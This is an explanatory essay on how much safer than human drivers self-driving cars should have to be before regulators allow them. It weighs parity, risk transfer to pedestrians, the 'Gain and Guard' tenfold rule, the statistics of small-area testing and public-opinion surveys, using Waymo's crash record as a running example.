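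The same comparison can also show whether the automated driver deserves credit for a robotaxi's record. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet with 10% fewer deaths than average, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. A person driving one of those cars would be safer than the computer. They call this a "risk subsidy" because the braking system offsets the computer's mistakes. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, even though their cars did much better than the national average. Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars largely rules out this explanation for Waymo's record, but a company claiming a 10% or 20% improvement should have to rule it out too.

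Equipping human drivers with automatic braking would take years, as would replacing them. It would also expose them to a risk that robotaxi fleets face, which is that one software fault can affect many cars at once. If millions of people relied on braking software from a few suppliers, they would still choose their own routes and speeds, but a bad update could make many of their cars brake wrongly on the same day. Unneeded braking already happens. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking for no apparent reason, and Cummings notes that cars from many manufacturers have done the same.

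## Should self-driving cars have to be safer than human drivers, and by how much?

The simplest threshold is parity: a regulator allows a self-driving system once it does no more harm per mile than the human drivers it replaces. Some would add a small margin, such as the 10% in RAND's model of early deployment. Others want the cars to be five, ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers, and some object to judging them by total harm at all.

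### The case for parity

When a regulator keeps a safer system off the road, people drive most of those miles instead. Suppose the system has 20% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, people would have about 754 injury crashes over 200 million miles, which is roughly a year's driving for Waymo's fleet. The system would have about 603, so keeping it off the road for that year would lead to about 151 more injury crashes. The increase would be smaller if some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

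A reader of Changing Lanes argued that any larger multiple is arbitrary. A traffic authority that cut serious crashes by 25% would boast about it, and nobody would require a new roundabout to be ten times safer than the junction it replaced. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can study many existing roundabouts before they build another, while a new driving system has no such history. That difference justifies demanding stronger evidence that the system is safer, but it doesn't justify requiring a larger improvement.

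Another reader would allow systems slightly worse than human drivers, as long as the companies pay for all the harm their systems cause, because the law lets below-average people drive too. Koopman and Widen object to this kind of arrangement because it exposes today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones, and nobody knows whether or when the promised improvement will arrive.

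A more practical reason for a margin is that the comparison with human drivers may be wrong. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A company that used the wrong roads as its benchmark could make its cars appear several times safer than human drivers when they are no safer. If a company chooses the roads, the hours and the benchmark, the errors are likely to favour the company. Without that bias, uncertainty alone wouldn't justify a margin, because a system could as easily be safer than its estimate as less safe. A large margin would make small mismatches harmless, but it would also reject some systems that really are safer than human drivers.

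### Koopman and Widen's objections to net risk

Koopman and Widen accept that a self-driving system should do less total harm than human drivers, but they don't think this is enough. They think it also matters who gets hurt, how, and whether somebody could easily have prevented the harm.

**Risk transfer.** Self-driving cars can reduce total harm while increasing the risk to one group. Koopman and Widen list road workers, children, older people, cyclists and people with darker skin among the groups to watch. They cite a 2020 European Commission report on ethics, which recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

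Imagine a city with 10,000 road injuries a year, where a regulator can choose one of two systems to replace every driver:

| People injured per year | Human drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 8,500 | 5,100 | 6,400 |
| On foot | 1,000 | 1,300 | 900 |
| On bicycles | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,900 | 7,750 |

System A results in 850 fewer injuries a year than System B, but it injures 300 more pedestrians than human drivers do. System B is safer than human drivers for every group.

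System A cuts the risk of injury while riding in a car by 40% but raises the risk while walking by 30%. Its defenders can argue that most residents do both, so most would be safer overall. That's true of people whose injury risk comes mainly from riding, but anyone who gets more than about 57% of their risk from walking would be less safe. This group is likely to include children and residents who can't afford a car, who get little of the benefit. A regulator could reasonably choose System B to protect them, though it should acknowledge the safety benefits it would give up by rejecting System A. The best outcome would be to make System A's developer fix whatever is hurting pedestrians.

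Waymo's record shows no such transfer of risk between the main groups of road users. Its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all at least 82% below the human benchmark. Those broad categories could still hide a problem with a smaller group, such as wheelchair users.

A designer could also transfer risk deliberately, by programming a car to hit one person to save several. Koopman and Widen suggest that, for now, a car that predicts it will hurt somebody should be allowed to brake or steer to reduce the harm, but not to endanger anyone who wasn't already in danger. It couldn't swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this may not minimise deaths, but such dilemmas should be very rare.

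**Negligent behaviour.** In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, automated cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The case has some basis in fact, since Tesla recalled cars in 2022 because their software didn't always bring them to a full stop at stop signs. Koopman and Widen think companies should obey traffic laws or lobby to change them.

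A supporter of parity could reply that 90% fewer deaths is still far better than human driving. But those cars and human drivers are not the only options, because the company could make the cars stop. The objection is a strong reason to order a correction, but it does little to justify bringing back human drivers while engineers make it.

Koopman and Widen advise counting all crashes, not only those a fleet causes, because a fleet could increase crashes without ever being legally at fault. They imagine robotaxis that brake so strangely that other drivers run into them twice as often as into ordinary cars.

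Safety regulators mostly deal with individual faults rather than overall crash rates. In the United States, NHTSA considers whether a particular feature creates an unreasonable risk, while British safety law generally requires companies to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Both standards depend partly on how easily the company could remove the danger. A low overall crash rate therefore doesn't protect a company from a recall. More worryingly, a system with many small weaknesses but no single obvious defect might stay on the road, because, according to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA would have to expand its usual approach dramatically to ban a vehicle for a poor overall crash rate.

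A company might distribute risk unfairly by testing unproven cars in poor neighbourhoods, where injured people would probably receive less compensation. It might also let a test driver take the blame for failures that the company made likely. Researchers call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact. Koopman and Widen apply the term to Uber's safety operator in Tempe, who was inattentive but worked for a company with serious safety failings.

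These objections support adding conditions to a permit, such as a limit on the risk to each group of road users and a duty to fix known faults, in addition to whatever average level of safety the regulator requires. They don't imply that self-driving cars must be safer by a particular multiple, because all of them could apply to a system ten times as safe as human drivers and none to a system only twice as safe.

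### Ten times safer on average, never worse anywhere

Families for Safe Streets combined a high average with a limit of this kind in June 2026. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* calls it the Gain and Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, a system would have to meet two requirements:

- **Gain:** its rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, averaged over all its authorised operating conditions according to how much it drives in each.
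- **Guard:** none of those rates is higher than the human rate in any single set of operating conditions.

An invented system shows why the rule has both parts:

| Conditions | System's miles | Injury crashes expected from people | System's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, by day | 80 million | 240 | 8 |
| Dry, at night | 18 million | 72 | 9 |
| Heavy rain | 2 million | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 100 million | 322 | 29 |

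This system is about 11 times safer than human drivers overall, so it meets the Gain requirement for injuries. But in heavy rain it is 20% more dangerous than human drivers, so it fails the Guard requirement. Its developer could improve it or keep it parked when it rains heavily.

A regulator should also compare total crashes rather than average the percentage reductions by mileage, because easy freeway miles can hide a mediocre record in the city. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on freeways and six per million in the city. A system has 95% fewer crashes than people over 90 million freeway miles and 50% fewer over 10 million city miles. Averaging those reductions by mileage gives 90.5%, just over a tenfold improvement. But people would have had 150 crashes over the same miles and the system had 34.5, so it is only about four times safer.

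The framework would still allow supervised pilots, with example thresholds of two and four times safer than people. The pilots are part of a five-stage pathway from simulation to full deployment, and regulators decide when a company may advance. According to Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework and endorses it, the pilots give new companies a way to catch up with Waymo. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), written by the group's policy counsel, says the group's long-run goal is for self-driving cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

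Changing Lanes defends the tenfold figure by saying Waymo has already reached it. That is true for serious injuries, where a 95% reduction makes Waymo about 20 times safer than the human benchmark. But the rule also covers injuries and crashes in general, so read literally, it would keep Waymo in the pilot stages. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it about 5.6 times safer, and the 68% reduction IIHS found in police-reportable crashes makes it about three times safer.

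Waymo might not be able to become ten times safer than human drivers on injury crashes while people are still driving around it. It would have needed no more than about 102 injury crashes over its 271.3 million miles, and it had about 182. Of those, 88 were front-to-rear crashes, and in most of Waymo's recent front-to-rear crashes, another driver hit the Waymo from behind. If front-to-rear crashes stayed at 88, Waymo would have to cut all its other injury crashes from 94 to 14. Goodall argued more generally in 2021 that very large reductions in crashes aren't possible until at-fault human drivers are off the road.

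Under a strict reading of the tenfold requirement, pilot limits could keep Waymo from driving 100 million miles a year. If people drove those miles instead, the human benchmark implies about 310 more injury crashes a year. It would make more sense to apply the tenfold requirement to serious injuries and to crashes in which the robotaxi hits somebody, and to require a smaller improvement in the total. A limit on the total would still detect a fleet that provokes other drivers into hitting it.

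Under the framework, victims would also receive automatic payments, up to a set amount, from a fund that the whole industry pays into, without having to prove fault. Changing Lanes supports automatic payment but objects to dividing the cost by market share, because the safest companies would subsidise the most dangerous ones.

### Testing "never worse" in a small area

The Guard requirement is hard to verify because it divides a fleet's record into small pieces. The table uses Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes and the IIHS data's rate of 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles. The last column applies the rule of three at 95% confidence.

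| Miles driven in one area | Injury crashes expected from people | Fatal crashes expected from people | What a record with no crashes would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.75 | 0.004 | Very little |
| 2 million | 7.5 | 0.04 | No worse than people on injuries |
| 20 million | 75 | 0.4 | No worse than people on injuries |
| 140 million | 528 | 3.1 | No worse than people on injuries or deaths |

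Suppose a city has 50 such areas and a fleet drives 2 million miles in each. If the fleet is twice as deadly as human drivers in one area, it has about a 92% chance of no fatal crash there, so the danger would probably go unnoticed. If the fleet is instead ten times safer than human drivers everywhere, it has about a 20% chance of a fatal crash somewhere in the city. One fatal crash in 2 million miles is about 23 times the human rate, so a regulator who judged the fleet by that area's rate alone could disqualify it because of a chance event, even though it is much safer than human drivers.

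Changing Lanes proposes judging each area by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations instead of deaths, which are much rarer. In the Swiss Re study, human drivers would have had roughly three property-damage claims per million miles, so 2 million miles should produce about six. Violations are even more common, but a fleet with few of them could still have a rare, lethal fault.

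Counting these events helps a lot but doesn't fully solve the problem. In an area where human drivers would have 7.5 injury crashes, a fleet must have two or fewer to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet that is ten times safer would pass this test about 96% of the time, but if it had to pass in 50 such areas, it would pass in all of them only about 12% of the time.

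Regulators could reverse the burden of proof and act only when a fleet's record is clearly worse than that of human drivers. They might investigate an area after 13 or more injury crashes, a total average human drivers would reach only about 4% of the time. But a fleet 50% more dangerous than human drivers would stay below 13 about 65% of the time. Officials have to choose whether they would rather investigate some safe fleets or miss some dangerous ones, or else use larger areas and wait for more miles.

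Changing Lanes suggests that states agree in advance on one list of operating conditions and on the mileage needed to draw conclusions about them. This would stop companies that have seen the results from combining an area where their cars did badly with one where they did well, and critics from defining an area narrowly around a single crash.

### How safe do people want the cars to be?

In surveys, most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver, partly because they think they are much safer than average themselves. Nees (2019) surveyed US drivers online in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* Goodall reports that 81% of the 504 participants rated themselves safer than the median driver, and the typical participant thought they were safer than 74% of drivers. About two-thirds wanted self-driving cars to be safer than themselves before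 the cars could use public roads.

It isn't obvious how to turn such answers into a threshold. Goodall imagines a driver who is safer than 40% of drivers, believes they are safer than 70%, and wants a car that is safer than 90%. This driver might want a car that is actually safer than 90% of drivers, or one that is 20 percentage points above their own actual rank, which would make it safer than only 60%. A very high percentile could also be impossible to meet, because many people never crash, so a car that had to match the safest 1% might not be allowed a single crash.

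In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people about death rates. The participants lived in Tianjin, China, according to Goodall. Each judged the risks of only one type of car, self-driving or human-driven. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the researchers concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers and would broadly accept them if they were a hundred times as safe.

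Goodall's reanalysis shows how much the required safety multiple depends on the comparison. Half the participants accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from self-driving cars, a sevenfold difference. The self-driving figure is one-fortieth of the actual US rate in 2018. Participants also wanted human drivers to be more than 80% safer than American drivers are. They may have been misled, since the survey told them that US death rates were about a quarter of their true level.

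*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, a later paper by Liu, Wang and Vincent, found a similar multiple. Across four studies in China and South Korea, participants in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. When told that a self-driving car and a human-driven car were equally safe, people accepted less risk from the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because it caused stronger negative feelings.

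In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested two explanations for these demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. One is that people overrate their own driving, and the other is that they hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In the first study, which analysed answers from 1,745 Americans, half said how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human taxi driver.

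Only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median participant believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars, and these self-ratings predicted the level of safety they demanded better than age or sex did. Distrust of machines also mattered, but mainly at high levels of safety. People were clearly more willing to ride with a human driver than with a machine when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

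The scale in that study didn't let anyone rate themselves as worse than average, so the researchers used percentiles in the next study and again found that people overrated themselves. In the third, they tried to correct people's inflated view of their driving and concluded that both biases are hard to overcome.

The British government instead gave people time to learn about the subject. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Most participants considered the average driver too low a standard. The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had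 been unsure.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the organisers may have influenced the result by presenting the benchmark as a "golden standard" well above average driving. Even so, the discussions showed that participants mostly described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than as a crash rate. They also tended to assume that a careful driver would have avoided almost any crash they were shown, which no real driver could do. One participant argued that machines should get some of the leniency people get, since nobody would ban all human drivers after one accident.

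None of these studies focused on regular robotaxi users, and the US and Chinese surveys predate Waymo's large commercial fleets. Experience with the cars could plausibly change people's answers. The British participants expected to demand less proof once the technology was familiar, as they already do with planes. Some people find Waymo's cars safe enough to ride in, but these passengers tend to be people who trusted the cars beforehand, and their choice to ride doesn't show what pedestrians would accept.

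### Should public demand set the threshold?

There is a good case for following public demand. Self-driving cars expose everyone on the roads to risk, including people who never ride in them, so a regulator shouldn't impose a level of risk that most people reject. Ignoring the public could also backfire. In ASIS International, Liu says that policymakers and the industry pay too little attention to what the public wants, and calls for a public debate to reach a consensus. Replying to readers who favoured parity, Changing Lanes argued that a high safety standard is the best way to win over undecided people, since many others oppose the technology however safe it is. It cited Cruise as an example of the setback that carelessness can cause.

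The case against high safety standards is that the demand for them rests partly on a mistake. If most drivers wrongly believe they would prevent two-thirds of crashes, a threshold based on their preferences would keep out cars that are safer than those drivers. The people hurt in the meantime would include passengers and pedestrians who never overrated anyone's driving. High standards also might not satisfy opponents of self-driving cars. One Changing Lanes reader expected them to keep demanding more however safe the cars became.

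Much of the survey evidence also concerns a different question from the one regulators face. Shariff and colleagues asked people what they would ride in, and 89% wouldn't ride in a car 10% safer than average. Those people wouldn't necessarily ban the car, since they could take another taxi. Nees asked about allowing cars on public roads, which is closer to the regulator's decision.

Public opinion is more useful for deciding what to protect than for deciding how many times safer self-driving cars should be. People can sensibly say whether pedestrians should ever face more risk so that passengers face less, or who should check a company's claims. About two-fifths of the British participants said they would trust independent certification or audits most, and about a fifth chose real-world casualty data. The surveys give multiples from about 4 to 100, depending on the question and the baseline,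 which is too wide a range for a regulator to base a requirement on.

### Is human driving too low a bar?

Some safety advocates reject the comparison with human drivers because human drivers kill so many people. The policy counsel of Families for Safe Streets says it is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. He would rather compare self-driving cars with commercial aviation, where independent officials certify systems before they carry passengers and investigators use each accident to improve the whole industry.

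Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* makes a similar case for public transport. It cites Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who reports that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. It also objects that robotaxis add traffic, citing a finding that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

Goodall's figures, mostly from 2008 to 2017, allow a rough comparison. The second row is hypothetical.

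| Mode | Deaths on board per 100 million passenger miles | Deaths of people outside per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Cars that are ten times safer | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| Buses | 0.015 | 1.6 |
| Passenger rail | 0.034 | not given |
| Commercial aviation | 0.001 | not given |

Buses are far safer than cars for the people on board, but per mile, a bus kills twice as many people outside it as a car does, though it also usually carries more passengers and runs on busier streets. Counting people inside and outside the vehicle, a bus with ten passengers causes about 0.18 deaths per 100 million passenger miles. A robotaxi ten times safer than today's cars would cause about 0.11 with one passenger, and a bus would need about 17 passengers to match it. Miles driven without passengers would raise the robotaxi's figure, and nobody has yet shown a tenfold reduction in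 deaths. Still, a tenfold improvement would remove most of public transport's current safety advantage over cars, though it would not reduce congestion.

Aviation is a less useful benchmark than it looks. By Goodall's figures, planes are about 280 times safer than cars per passenger mile but, because they travel so fast, only about 15 times safer per passenger hour. They also don't share their space with pedestrians. The advocates' case for independent certification doesn't depend on robotaxis ever matching planes' death rate.

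Like the comparison with better-equipped human drivers, these comparisons are more useful for deciding what to spend money on than for deciding whether to permit robotaxis, because refusing a permit doesn't add bus service. The comparison with public transport matters for the permit decision if robotaxis take many passengers from buses or slow the buses down. A city could address much of that directly by charging companies for miles driven without passengers or keeping their cars out of bus lanes.

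A threshold defined as a multiple of human safety also becomes stricter where streets are safer. At 2025 death rates, a rule requiring self-driving cars to be ten times safer than human drivers would allow at most 0.057 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 0.15 in Arizona. A system with a rate of 0.10 in both states would pass in Arizona and fail in Massachusetts. One Changing Lanes reader pointed out that a city that had made its roads as safe as possible might never be able to admit robotaxis, and wondered whether companies would start to oppose roundabouts because safer human driving makes the threshold harder to meet. A fixed maximum death rate for each type of road would avoid this problem, and regulators could lower it as the technology improved.
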